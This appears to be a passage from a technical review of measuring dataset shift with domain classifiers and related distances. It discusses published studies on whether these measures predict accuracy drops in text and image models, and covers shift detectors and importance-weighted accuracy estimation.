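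Covariate shift technically holds in this example, since no input occurs in both domains and therefore none has two different labels. (An ideal domain classifier would separate the points perfectly and give A = 0, so the example doesn't contradict the earlier guarantee.) Long texts also rarely occur in both domains. The book reviews and kitchen reviews probably have no text in common, so no set of labels could contradict an assumption of covariate shift. The paper proves that, without target labels, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn the target task from covariate shift plus a small class-based distance, or from covariate shift plus a small joint error.

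### Three cases where distance misleads

In the simplest case, the labels are reversed while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a data supplier switches its coding from 1 for positive to 1 for negative. The ideal average source probability stays at 0.5, but a task model that was 90% accurate is now 10% accurate. Every classifier's source and target errors add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the theorem allows any target error.

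Distance can also rank two possible sources in the wrong order. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on Source-guided Discrepancy* (Kuroki, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two features and two classes. Each class has 200 points, normally distributed with variance 1 around the centre in the table.

| Dataset | Centre of class 0 | Centre of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (−5, −3) | (5, −3) |
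| Source 1 | (−5, −5) | (5, −5) |
| Source 2 | (0, 3) | (2, −3) |

In both the target and source 1, the first feature determines the class. A linear classifier trained on source 1 makes no errors on the target, while one trained on source 2 misclassifies 49% of target examples. Yet the distance measured with a linear domain classifier, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.69 for source 1 and 0.49 for source 2. Source 1 differs from the target by two units in the second feature. This difference is enough to separate them fairly well, but it has nothing to do with the class.

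The wrong ranking is partly due to the linear domain classifier. For these distributions, an ideal domain classifier would give a 1 − 2A of about 0.55 for source 1 and 0.90 for source 2, which is the right order. But moving source 1 down another two units would raise its distance to 0.93 without changing the best boundary between its classes. Even an ideal domain classifier would then rank source 2, the useless source, as closer.

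Kuroki and colleagues propose source-guided discrepancy, a measure that also uses the source labels. They train a classifier g on the labelled source data, then train a second classifier of the same type to agree with g on source inputs and disagree with g on target inputs. The discrepancy is 1 minus the sum of the second classifier's error rates at these two tasks. If the source and target inputs are identical, agreeing more on one side means disagreeing less on the other, so the error rates add up to 1 and the discrepancy is 0. In the example, the discrepancy is 0.27 for source 1 and 0.49 for source 2, so it ranks them correctly.

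Like the symmetric-difference distance, this measure is based on the largest difference between domains in how often two classifiers disagree. The symmetric-difference distance considers all pairs of classifiers, whereas this measure considers only pairs that include the best classifier for the source. It is therefore never larger, and it is much faster to compute. By the paper's estimates, doubling the data multiplies the computing time by about 8, compared with up to 256 for an approximation to the symmetric-difference distance.

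Another test of source-guided discrepancy involved ranking ten sources of digit images, five clean and five with added noise, for a target of handwritten digits. The linear domain classifier gave every source a distance of 1, so it couldn't rank them. Source-guided discrepancy got better at ranking the clean sources first as the number of examples grew. Its bound on target error still includes the rate at which the best source classifier and the best target classifier disagree on target inputs, which can't be measured without target labels.

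The last case concerns internal features. Some methods train a network so that a domain classifier can't separate source from target in its features, hoping that a model that works on the source features will also work on the target features. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can fail. In its example, the source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with the label 1 above −½. The target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with the label 1 below 1½. The rule "1 between −½ and 1½" is correct on both, although the two sets of inputs don't overlap.

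Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both distributions uniform between 0 and 1. The average source probability rises from 0 to 0.5, its value for identical distributions. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any classifier that is right about a point in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so its two errors add up to 1. The alignment has therefore raised the joint error from 0 to 1, and a perfect source classifier gets every target input wrong.

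Covariate shift holds here for the original inputs but not for the features, so whether it holds depends on the representation as well as the data. This matters for distances like Elsahar and Gallé's PAD*, which uses the task model's last hidden layer. A low value of such a distance is weak evidence that the model will stay accurate on the target data, especially if training rewarded the network for making the domains hard to tell apart.

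When label proportions differ between domains, giving the features the same distribution in both makes some error unavoidable, because the model must then predict "positive" equally often in both. If 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, the model's error rates in the two domains add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment, but it is looser and gives only about 7 points here. They also trained feature-aligning networks to transfer between three collections of digit images whose label proportions differ. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, although source training accuracy kept rising. The fall fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't isolate label proportions as the cause.

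### Separating a change of inputs from a change of rule

With target labels, one can measure the part of a shift that a domain classifier misses. Oda trains two domain classifiers, one on the inputs alone and one on the inputs together with their task labels. In the reviews example, the second would receive each text and whether it is positive or negative. Comparing their held-out log losses splits the total difference between the datasets into two parts:

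input part = ln 2 − log loss of the classifier without labels

rule part = log loss of the classifier without labels − log loss of the classifier with labels.

For ideal classifiers, the input part is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the rule part is the information that a label adds about which domain an example came from once the input is known. Under covariate shift, the relation between input and label is the same in both domains, so the label adds no information and the rule part is 0, however large the shift.

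If the inputs are unchanged and each has one definite label, the rule part divided by ln 2 is the share of inputs whose label has changed. For an input whose label has changed, the classifier without labels gives each origin a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, while the classifier with labels identifies the origin with certainty, for a loss of zero. Changing the labels of a tenth of the reviews therefore gives a rule part of 0.069, and reversing every label gives the maximum, 0.693.

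Oda tested whether different measures score a change of rule higher than a change of inputs, using 202 pairs of datasets. The rule part did so every time, for an AUC of 1.0. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares only inputs, always scored the change of inputs higher, for an AUC of 0. In another test, swapping two easily confused classes of forest cover in a region with 22% of the data left every measure based on inputs at zero but raised the rule part to nine standard deviations above its usual noise.

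A nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity also scored 1.0 on the 202 pairs, so showing an advantage for classifiers required higher dimensions. In the scaling experiment, two features carried information, the rest were noise, and the rule changed for 30% of inputs. With 6,000 examples per side, the nearest-neighbour estimate was perfect up to 32 features, fell to an AUC of 0.72 at 64 and was no better than chance at 256. Random forests were perfect up to 128 features.

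More data helped the classifiers. Random forests were reliable up to 64 features with 1,000 examples per side and up to 256 with 12,000, and gradient boosting with 12,000 was perfect even at 512. The nearest-neighbour estimate was not reliable beyond 64 features at any sample size tested. The classifier results are encouraging for text embeddings, which often have hundreds of dimensions, but the test data had two useful features and the rest were noise, which is not how real embeddings are structured.

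A poor classifier without labels inflates the rule part, because the classifier with labels may use them to recover information about the inputs that the first one missed. In the exception that Oda constructed, the relation between input and label had not changed, but linear classifiers gave a rule part of 0.024, while gradient boosting gave −0.003. A poor classifier with labels lowers the rule part and so hides a real change.

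All of this requires labelled target examples, which can also be used to measure the performance drop directly. A hundred are enough to estimate an error rate near 10% to within about six percentage points, while the scaling experiment used thousands per side. Splitting the shift into a change of inputs and a change of rule is more useful for finding out why accuracy fell, since a change of rule calls for new labels and retraining, while reweighting the old data may be enough for a change of inputs. The split doesn't measure harm, because reversing the labels gives the same rule part whether the task model was 90% or 10% accurate before.

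Even with target labels, the split has little to offer when the inputs are easy to separate. The two parts together can't exceed ln 2, the total uncertainty about an example's origin, so

rule part ≤ ln 2 − input part.

The right-hand side is the log loss of the ideal classifier without labels. If that loss is 0.05, as it might be for two text domains with distinctive vocabularies, the rule part is at most 0.05, even if every label has been reversed. In Zhao and colleagues' original example, where the inputs don't overlap, the rule part is 0 whatever the labels are. In such cases, a low value means only that there were hardly any comparable inputs on which to check the rule, and Oda recommends deferring the decision instead of concluding that the rule is the same.

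## Measured links between separability and accuracy loss

Theory does not establish whether larger distances bring larger accuracy drops in practice, because the drop also depends on which inputs the task model gets wrong. If that dependence were about the same for every target, the drop would rise steadily with the distance, and a line fitted to a few labelled targets would predict the drop on a new one. Researchers have tested this mostly on text, with models from 2019 to 2023 that are small or outdated by current standards. Their results range from no correlation to a correlation above 0.9.

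### Predicting the drop from a fitted line

Elsahar and Gallé ran the most direct test. They trained a task model on one domain and, for several other labelled domains, measured both the distance from the source and the performance drop. They fitted a straight line to these points. For a new target without labels, they measured the distance and used the line to predict the performance drop.

The sentiment classification experiments used reviews from 23 domains: 21 types of Amazon product, Yelp, and IMDB films. Each domain served as the source for the other 22, giving 506 pairs. The part-of-speech tagging experiments used eight collections of English sentences, giving 56 pairs. The task models were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that transformers have since replaced.

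They computed PAD from the text itself and PAD* from the task model's last hidden layer. They tried PAD* because some features reveal the domain but are irrelevant to the task. For example, the "To:" line in a newsgroup post is a very good indicator of the group but helps little in finding people's names. A task model that ignores such features should retain less information about them in its last layer.

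The table gives the errors in the predicted accuracy drops, in percentage points. The baseline always predicts the average drop on the labelled domains. Calibrated confidence, included for comparison, uses the fall in the task model's average confidence from source to target.

| Predictor | Sentiment, mean error | Sentiment, largest error | Tagging, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (baseline) | 5.20 | 12.77 | 1.06 |
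| PAD | 2.51 | 8.16 | 1.24 |
| PAD* | 2.15 | 4.64 | 0.89 |
| Calibrated confidence | 2.67 | 8.13 | 1.12 |

For sentiment, predicting accuracy loss from PAD gave half the baseline's error. If PAD is 1 − 2A, as its formula suggests, where A is the average source probability, this is also direct evidence about A, because a straight line fitted to either quantity makes the same predictions.

An average error of 2.51 points is useful but not very precise. If the task model gets 15% of target reviews wrong, about 130 labelled target reviews would estimate its accuracy equally well, and about 175 would do as well as PAD*. Fitting the line requires labelled test sets from many other domains (21 for sentiment), so the method is worth using mainly for someone who already has those sets and expects many new targets.

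For tagging, PAD did worse than the baseline. The drops varied so little that guessing the average was off by only about a point, and the line was fitted to only six other labelled domains, so noise could easily change its slope. If the predictor is normally distributed and unrelated to the drop, the line's expected squared error is (n − 2)/(n − 3) times that of the average, where n is the number of labelled domains. This ratio is 1.06 for 21 domains and 1.33 for six, so with six domains the line's typical error is about 15% larger. PAD's error in tagging was 17% larger than the baseline's, about what one would expect if PAD were unrelated to the drop.

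### A tag that changes the distance but not the task

Elsahar and Gallé then added a tag to the start of every sentiment review, one tag for source reviews and another for target reviews. The tag is unrelated to whether a review is positive, but a domain classifier can use it alone to tell source reviews from target reviews. They repeated the experiment on the tagged reviews.

| Predictor | Mean error with tags | Largest error with tags |
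|---|---|---|
| Average drop (baseline) | 4.35 | 10.79 |
| PAD | 4.35 | 10.79 |
| PAD* | 4.60 | 10.77 |
| Calibrated confidence | 2.81 | 5.48 |

PAD was 1.00 for every pair, which corresponds to an average source probability of 0. Because every labelled domain is at the same distance, the fitted line can only predict the average drop, so PAD's errors are identical to the baseline's. Calibrated confidence did almost as well as before, because it comes from the task model's predictions, on which the tag has little effect.

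The failure of PAD* is more surprising, since the last layer was supposed to filter out irrelevant features. Elsahar and Gallé traced it to the depth of the task model. In models with two layers, PAD* was between about 0.96 and 1.00 for all pairs, so the tag was still easy to detect in the last layer. In models with five layers, the values again varied more widely, from roughly 0.6 upwards. When the models compared all had the same depth, the tag badly damaged PAD*'s predictions only if they were very shallow.

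Elsahar and Gallé suggest that the higher layers of deep models learn to ignore the tag. Training does not guarantee this. Every source review has the same tag, so the tag never causes errors that would train the task model to ignore it.

Real data often contain text similar to these tags, such as a website's standard footer or a new template for customer emails. The task model receives this text, so removing only the fields it never receives doesn't solve the problem. An analyst would have to notice such text and remove it by hand, or use features from a deep enough layer and hope that the model has learned to ignore it.

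### Correlations across pairs of domains

Kashyap and colleagues compared 12 distance measures on 130 pairs of domains. They used DistilBERT, a transformer with 66 million parameters, for part-of-speech tagging, finding names in text, and sentiment classification. The table gives the correlation between the performance drop and each of five measures.

| Measure | Tagging | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
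| PAD | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Jensen–Shannon, word frequencies | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Rényi, word frequencies | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| Cosine | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

PAD was the best of the 12 measures for tagging. For sentiment, all three divergences between word frequencies clearly beat it, even though they need no trained classifier. Kashyap and colleagues call PAD a reliable indicator of performance drop. That seems too strong, since a correlation of 0.5 means that distance accounts for a quarter of the variation in the drop.

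A measure needs a correlation of about 0.87 with the accuracy drop to halve the baseline's error, as PAD did in Elsahar and Gallé's study. Their result probably differs from that of Kashyap and colleagues partly because Elsahar and Gallé fitted a separate line for each source domain, and so for each task model. In their plots, the relation between distance and accuracy drop differed between sources. Kashyap and colleagues report a single correlation per task across all pairs, which mixes robust task models with fragile ones.

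Chance may also have played a part. Five sentiment domains make only 20 pairs. If those pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for PAD's correlation of 0.538 would run from about 0.13 to 0.79. The real uncertainty is larger because some pairs share a domain.

There is also a reason word frequencies might work better than a classifier that reads whole texts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of word frequencies is what an ideal domain classifier would measure if it received one random word at a time. A single word is usually weak evidence of which domain it came from, but 50 words together can be enough to identify the domain.

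Suppose there are only two kinds of word. In one pair of domains, the first kind makes up 65% of words in the source and 35% in the target. In another pair, the shares are 75% and 25%. The word-level divergence is 0.046 for the first pair and 0.131 for the second, nearly three times as much. But an ideal classifier that reads 50 independently drawn words is right 98.5% of the time for the first pair and 99.99% for the second, so PAD on the 0–1 scale is 0.97 and 1.00. PAD barely separates the two pairs because both values are close to its maximum. If average source probabilities are all close to 0, scoring single sentences instead of whole documents could therefore be worth trying.

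Kashyap and colleagues suggest that the correlations may also be modest because a dataset is not necessarily a domain. They computed silhouette scores, which are near 1 when examples are much closer to their own dataset than to any other, 0 when datasets overlap, and negative when examples are closer to another dataset. Almost all the scores were negative and close to 0. The clearest exception was the word-frequency divergence for sentiment, which scored +0.02 and was also among the measures that best tracked the drop in performance. If each dataset mixes several domains, a single distance between two datasets averages over texts that the shift may affect quite differently.

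Results for a single measure can also depend on how it is computed and what it is correlated with. Cosine distance was useless for sentiment in Kashyap and colleagues' experiment, but Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2020), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits*, found it the best of five measures on 16 domains of product and film reviews, with a correlation of 0.79. Guo and colleagues compared the average embeddings of two domains, while Kashyap and colleagues compared individual texts. Guo and colleagues also correlated distance with accuracy on the target rather than with the drop in accuracy. They tried PAD as well, and it did well on most of their tests, but they left it out because it was slow to compute and they wanted a measure that a network could minimise during training.

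### The same domains with four kinds of training

Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, found no correlation between PAD and accuracy on the target. They used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, which make 12 pairs, and BERT, a transformer with 110 million parameters. They trained it in four ways:

- on labelled source reviews only;
- on labelled source reviews, after further pretraining on unlabelled target reviews;
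- with adversarial training, which rewards the network for features that a domain classifier can't separate;
- with their own method, UDALM, which keeps practising on target text, by filling in masked words, while it learns the task from source labels.

For each kind of training, they computed PAD by training a linear classifier on BERT's vectors for whole reviews, with 2,000 reviews from each domain. They then averaged PAD over the 12 pairs.

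Adversarial training and further pretraining lowered PAD by similar amounts, but adversarial training had the highest average target error of the four models (12.3%), while further pretraining had the second lowest (9.2%). UDALM had the lowest error (8.3%), although its PAD was not much lower than that of the model trained only on source reviews, which had an error of 10.1%.

This does not contradict Elsahar and Gallé, because they kept the task model fixed and changed the target, whereas Karouzos and colleagues kept the domain pairs fixed and changed the task model. The finding of no correlation therefore rests on four averages. It shows that, contrary to what theory would suggest, a model whose features are harder to separate isn't necessarily more accurate, but it doesn't show whether more distant targets are harder for a given model.

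The accuracies for individual pairs point to another difficulty. Without any adaptation, a model trained on book reviews classified 91.8% of kitchen reviews correctly but only 89.5% of DVD reviews, although DVD reviews seem closer to book reviews than kitchen reviews do. A model trained on kitchen reviews classified 88.2% of book reviews correctly, 3.6 points less than in the other direction. A symmetric distance cannot account for that gap, because it is the same in both directions. Perhaps kitchen reviews are easier to classify.

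### When the target is a harder domain

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) separates the difficulty of a domain from the performance lost because of a shift. In its example, a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on a new one, a drop of 15 points. If a model trained on the new domain scores 80 there, 10 of the 15 points are due to the new domain being harder and 5 to training on a different domain.

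They call the 15 points the source drop, which is the performance drop as defined at the start, and the 5 points the target drop. The two are related by

source drop = target drop + (source model's score on the source − target model's score on the target).

The term in brackets is the difference in difficulty. Nobody can compute it, or the target drop, without labelled target data.

Their study covered seven language tasks, 21 models and more than 14,000 shifts. They measured distance by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between word frequencies and did not train a domain classifier. The table gives the rank correlations between this divergence and each kind of drop. "Fine-tuned" models are transformers with up to 737 million parameters, trained on the source domain. "Prompted" models are large language models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, given a few worked examples from the source domain.

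| Task | Fine-tuned, source drop | Fine-tuned, target drop | Prompted, source drop | Prompted, target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Sentiment about specific aspects | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Question answering | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Question generation | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
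| Summarisation | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Title generation | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

For fine-tuned models, the correlation between distance and the source drop was below 0.1 in five of the seven tasks. The two exceptions, both sentiment tasks, had the largest average drops, 3.5 and 23 points. In question generation the average drop was only 0.17 points, so there was hardly any loss to predict. Much of the other evidence comes from product reviews, so it probably makes distance look more useful than it is for other tasks.

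The difference in difficulty predicted the source drop much better, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.98 for fine-tuned models. A symmetric distance can't capture this difference, because swapping source and target changes the sign of the difference but leaves the distance the same. Over a complete set of pairs in both directions, the correlation between the two is therefore exactly zero, so differences in difficulty act as noise when we predict the drop from distance.

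Distance therefore has the same covariance with both kinds of drop, so its correlation is weaker with whichever drop varies more. In question generation, the standard deviation was 2.29 points for the source drop and 0.46 for the target drop. A correlation of 0.19 with the target drop should then correspond to about 0.04 with the source drop, and Calderon and colleagues found 0.02. This calculation is exact only for ordinary correlations and a single model, whereas theirs are rank correlations averaged over models, and it doesn't fit the sentiment results well. The ideal average source probability is also symmetric, so it has the same limitation.

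The results for prompted models are weaker evidence than they look. To save money, Calderon and colleagues tested these models on only three domains per task, which gives three distinct distances, each counted in both directions. The shift was also mild, because the source domain supplied only a few examples in the prompt and no training data. The average drop was between 0.1 and 3.4 points. GPT-4 and Llama 2 are also several generations behind the models in use in 2026. The experiment has little bearing on a company that tests a language model on labelled prompts and then receives different prompts in use, because the source in that case is the labelled test set.

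### A correlation above 0.9

The strongest result comes from image classification. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-readable concepts, such as "striped" or "red", and uses them to predict the image's class. Developers often have no concept labels for their own images, so they train the concept classifiers on another collection. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether PAD between the two collections indicates how much accuracy the concept classifiers lose.

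The first test used four collections of synthetic images: single shapes, two kinds of image with several shapes, and abstract patterns. Each collection served as both source and target, giving 16 combinations. Across these combinations, PAD computed from an image network's features had a correlation above 0.9 with the difference between the concept classifiers' error rates on source and target. A second test with bird photographs and a general collection of concept images gave a correlation above 0.85.

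These numbers are not comparable with those from text, because both grids include the diagonal, where a collection is compared with itself. PAD and the change in error are both near zero there, and a cluster of such points greatly raises the correlation. If the 12 other combinations in the larger grid showed no correlation, and each quantity had a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, adding four points at zero would raise the correlation to 0.86.

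The bird test has only four points, two of them on the diagonal. Even if the larger distance went with the smaller error in the other two, the correlation could still be 0.85. This happens if each quantity is 20% above its mean over those two points at one of them and 20% below it at the other.

The way Schmalwasser and colleagues built their training data also links error to the distance between the collections. According to their pseudocode, the positive examples of each concept come from the source collection and the negative ones from the target. If the collections look different, a classifier can fit this data by recognising the collection instead of the concept. It will then tend to label target images as negative, whether or not they show the concept. The easier the collections are to tell apart, the more likely the concept classifier is to learn this shortcut, which makes it partly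 a domain classifier.

Other results in the same paper fit the high correlation less well. In one experiment, the accuracy of concept classifiers trained on one of the multi-shape collections fell from 100% on that collection to 70% on single shapes. Classifiers trained on abstract patterns lost less accuracy, falling from 98% to 77%, even though abstract patterns were the most distant collection.

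The complete models stayed 100% accurate with each of the four collections, because the researchers trained the last step, from concepts to classes, on labelled target data, and it compensated for the bad concepts. When they replaced this step with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, accuracy with the abstract patterns fell to 21%. The effect of the same shift on accuracy therefore depended on the last step, which was not part of the domain classifier's input.

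### Choosing the labelled domains

A fitted line also depends on the shifts used to fit it. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested this with 12 neural networks trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained domain classifiers on the internal features of those networks, computed PAD and AUC, and fitted lines using artificial distortions of the photographs, such as blur.

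The lines worked well on new kinds of distortion. Assuming no drop in accuracy gave an average error of 33 points, while PAD and AUC were both off by less than 8. The same lines failed on natural shifts, which included sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. Assuming no drop gave an error of 23 points, and neither PAD nor AUC did significantly better. Blurred photographs and sketches can be equally easy to tell from ordinary photographs but differ in how hard they are to classify.

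Guillory and colleagues also tested the methods on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its makers selected to fool ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy fell by 87 points on average. Fitting the lines to natural shifts instead of distortions improved every method's predictions, but PAD and AUC still did worse than using the classifier's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy, and that estimate was off by 48 points.

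Elsahar and Gallé also repeated their regressions with random subsets of the labelled domains. The error fell as they added domains, and they considered it acceptable with three or more. Three domains may be enough to make predictions for a similar fourth, but the ImageNet results suggest that even many distortions would not be enough for sketches.

Anyone with several labelled domains can check whether distance predicts the accuracy drop for their own task model. They can leave out one domain at a time, fit the line to the rest, predict the drop on the omitted domain, and compare the errors with those from guessing the average drop. It also helps to leave out whole groups of similar domains, such as all the distortions or all the film reviews, because the next target may not resemble any of the labelled ones. If the line doesn't beat the average, there is no reason to trust its prediction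 for a new target.

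## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A line fitted to labelled domains predicts a loss of accuracy. A simpler monitor raises an alarm whenever it detects a difference between new and old data, and it is useful only if most detectable shifts are harmful. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this was true for 14 shifts.

### Alarms on harmless data

Nguyen and colleagues used TabPFN and TabICL as task models, two networks pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Each reads a table of labelled examples and classifies new rows without further training. For images and text, another network first turned each input into a row of numbers. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, roughly the largest drop that chance could plausibly produce with 1,280 examples. Each detector received batches of 128 unlabelled examples, with its threshold set to raise an alarm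 on 5% of source batches.

One of the 15 existing detectors in the comparison, H-divergence, is a domain classifier, according to the appendix. It uses logistic regression on the task model's internal features to tell the model's labelled examples from the new batch. Its score is its accuracy on held-out examples, so the results don't cover the average source probability. The table gives the share of batches that set off an alarm for H-divergence and for CALD, the method Nguyen and colleagues propose.

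| Shift | Accuracy drop, points | Domain classifier | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, men to women | −9.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hospital readmission, emergency to planned | −2.3 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Amazon ratings, new reviewers | 1.5 | 81% | 8% | 13% |
| Credit default, university to graduate school | 2.8 | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Census income, between states | 3.1 | 90% | 2% | 58% |
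| Bank marketing, summer to autumn 2008 | 4.4 | 68% | 98% | 100% |
| Faces, hair colour and gender re-paired | 4.5 | 100% | 73% | 3% |
| Online comments, identity groups mentioned | 7.4 | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 8.9 | 100% | 19% | 100% |
| Birds, unusual backgrounds | 11.6 | 100% | 46% | 99% |
| Small photographs, collected again | 12.4 | 50% | 100% | 99% |
| Heart disease, Cleveland to Hungary | 15.6 | 100% | 71% | 71% |
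| Photographs to art and sketches | 27.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forest cover, higher altitude | 83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On average, the domain classifier raised an alarm on 89% of harmful batches and 91% of harmless ones, so its alarms did not distinguish between the two. A stricter threshold is unlikely to fix this, because the classifier already misses half the batches of re-collected photographs, where accuracy falls by 12 points, yet flags every batch from four of the harmless shifts. The average source probability would probably do no better, because it too depends only on how separable the source and target inputs are.

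The threshold of 4.8 points reflects sampling noise, not how much extra error a user would tolerate. The shift in the face photographs counts as harmless even though it almost doubles TabPFN's error rate, from 4.8% to 9.2%. Excluding the two borderline cases, faces and bank marketing, the domain classifier still raised an alarm on 94% of batches from the other five harmless shifts.

CALD briefly retrains the last layers of the task model to classify 128 labelled source examples correctly while disagreeing with the model's earlier predictions on the new batch. These aims conflict when the batch resembles the source data, which keeps the loss on the labelled examples high. They usually conflict less when the batch is shifted, so CALD raises an alarm if that loss is unusually low.

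CALD raised an alarm on 95% of harmful batches and 43% of harmless ones with TabICL, and on 77% and 53% with TabPFN. These results may slightly overstate its performance, because the learning rate was chosen using data already known to be shifted. With both models, CALD almost always raised a false alarm on the bank and hospital data. Like total variation distance, it responds to changes anywhere in the inputs, not only where the model makes mistakes. It also misses changes in the labelling rule. When Nguyen and colleagues permuted the labels, accuracy fell by between 52 and 98 points, but on nine of ten datasets CALD's AUC stayed within 0.03 of its value without a shift.

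### Reweighting labelled source errors

A domain classifier's scores can also help estimate accuracy. When the source and target samples are the same size, the odds that an input is from the target, (1 − s)/s, equal the density ratio q/p. Importance weighting multiplies each labelled source example by this ratio, so the weighted source sample resembles the target. In the length example, the weights are 0.4 for long reviews, 1 for medium and 2.5 for short. The table shows these weights applied to 1,000 labelled book reviews, using the earlier task model's error rates of 5%, 10% and 30% for the three lengths.

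| Length | Book reviews | Errors | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 500 | 25 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Medium | 300 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Short | 200 | 60 | 2.5 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 115 | | 190 |

The weights also add up to 1,000, so the estimated target error is 0.19. This estimate is exactly right, and it required no labelled kitchen reviews.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted reviews now dominate it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000²/1,630, or about 613, which is 61% of the sample. But this is only a rule of thumb, and in this case it overstates the precision. The task model's errors are concentrated on short reviews, which have the largest weights, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 490 labelled kitchen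 reviews.

The average source probability A limits how well reweighting can work. In large samples, the effective share of the source sample is one divided by the target average of q/p. Since s = 1/(1 + q/p) is a convex function of q/p, the average of s is at least one divided by one plus the average of q/p. Rearranging gives

effective share ≤ A/(1 − A).

If A is 0.10, the effective sample size is at most 11% of the source sample, and if A is 0.01, at most about 1%. The true share can be far lower. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means d apart, it is exp(−d²). When d is 2, A is still 0.225, but 5,000 labelled source examples have an effective size of about 92. When d is 3, their effective size is less than one. The effective size computed from a real sample can be too high, because the rare source examples that would have the largest weights are probably missing from the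 sample.

Reweighting cannot estimate errors on inputs that never occur in the source. If 20% of kitchen reviews are like this and the weighted error on the rest is 10%, the target error could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. Reweighting also fails if the labelling rule changes. With the new rule from the earlier example, the true target error is 24%, but the estimate stays at 19%.

Miscalibrated scores also cause errors. For example, doubling the classifier's log-odds changes the weights to 0.16, 1 and 6.25, which raises the estimated error from 19% to 25%, even after dividing by the sum of the weights. The weights should average 1 over the source data, but here they average 1.63, which is one warning sign of miscalibration.

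A more recent method, PAPE, uses these weights to monitor models that output a probability for one of two classes. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) describes the method; three of the paper's four authors work at NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software. PAPE recalibrates the task model's confidence, which is the probability the model gives to its own answer. Suppose the model in the table reports a confidence of 0.885 for every review. This matches its accuracy on book reviews but is too high for kitchen reviews, of which it gets only 81% right. After weighting, the share of book reviews it classifies correctly at this confidence becomes 0.81, so PAPE replaces 0.885 with 0.81. It then averages the corrected confidences over the target examples. Unlike plain reweighting, PAPE is not harmed by errors in the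 weights if the original confidence is already right for each kind of review.

Białek and colleagues prove that PAPE's error in estimating accuracy is at most the calibration error that remains on the target data, which can't be measured without target labels. They tested PAPE on US census data, with 959 dataset-model combinations and more than 36,000 batches of 2,000 people. It estimated accuracy and two other performance measures better than every method they compared it with. The labelled data came from 2016 and the target data from the same state in 2017 and 2018, so the shifts were probably mild and the overlap large. PAPE still needs overlap and an unchanged labelling rule.

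### Labelling the most target-like examples

If someone can label a few target examples, the domain classifier can help choose them. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) proposes labelling those that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target and checking the task model's answers on them. If the model does badly on these examples, the shift is probably harmful.

Two of their examples show shifts that are easy to detect but harmless. In one, they split a dataset of photographs of objects on a turntable, using angles from 0° to 175° as the source and the rest as the target. Their tests detected the difference, but the task model was just as accurate on the new angles. In the other, they found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

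The heuristic tests whether the task model makes more errors on target-like inputs, which unlabelled data can't show. It can't be treated as an estimate of target accuracy, though Rabanser and colleagues report that it came close with only one label per 100 to 1,000 examples. In the length example, the short reviews are the most target-like. The first model gets 30% of them wrong, compared with 19% of all kitchen reviews. For the model that is better on short reviews, the heuristic gives an error of 5%, but the target error is 11.5%. In both cases, the heuristic gets the direction of the change in error right but exaggerates its size.

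That exaggeration makes harm easier to detect. With 50 labelled short reviews, the first model's error is likely to be nearly three standard errors above its source error of 11.5%. With 50 random kitchen reviews, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. Labelling some reviews at every level of source probability, and weighting each level's error by its share of the target, also gives an unbiased estimate.

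Domain classifiers work poorly with few target examples. In simulated shifts that Rabanser and colleagues created from two image collections, the classifier detected 21% of shifts with 100 target examples and 67% with 10,000. Tests that compared the task model's output probabilities on source and target data detected 47% and 79%. The domain classifier probably did worse because it has to learn from half of the new sample, whereas the task model is already trained.

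### Estimates from the task model's confidence

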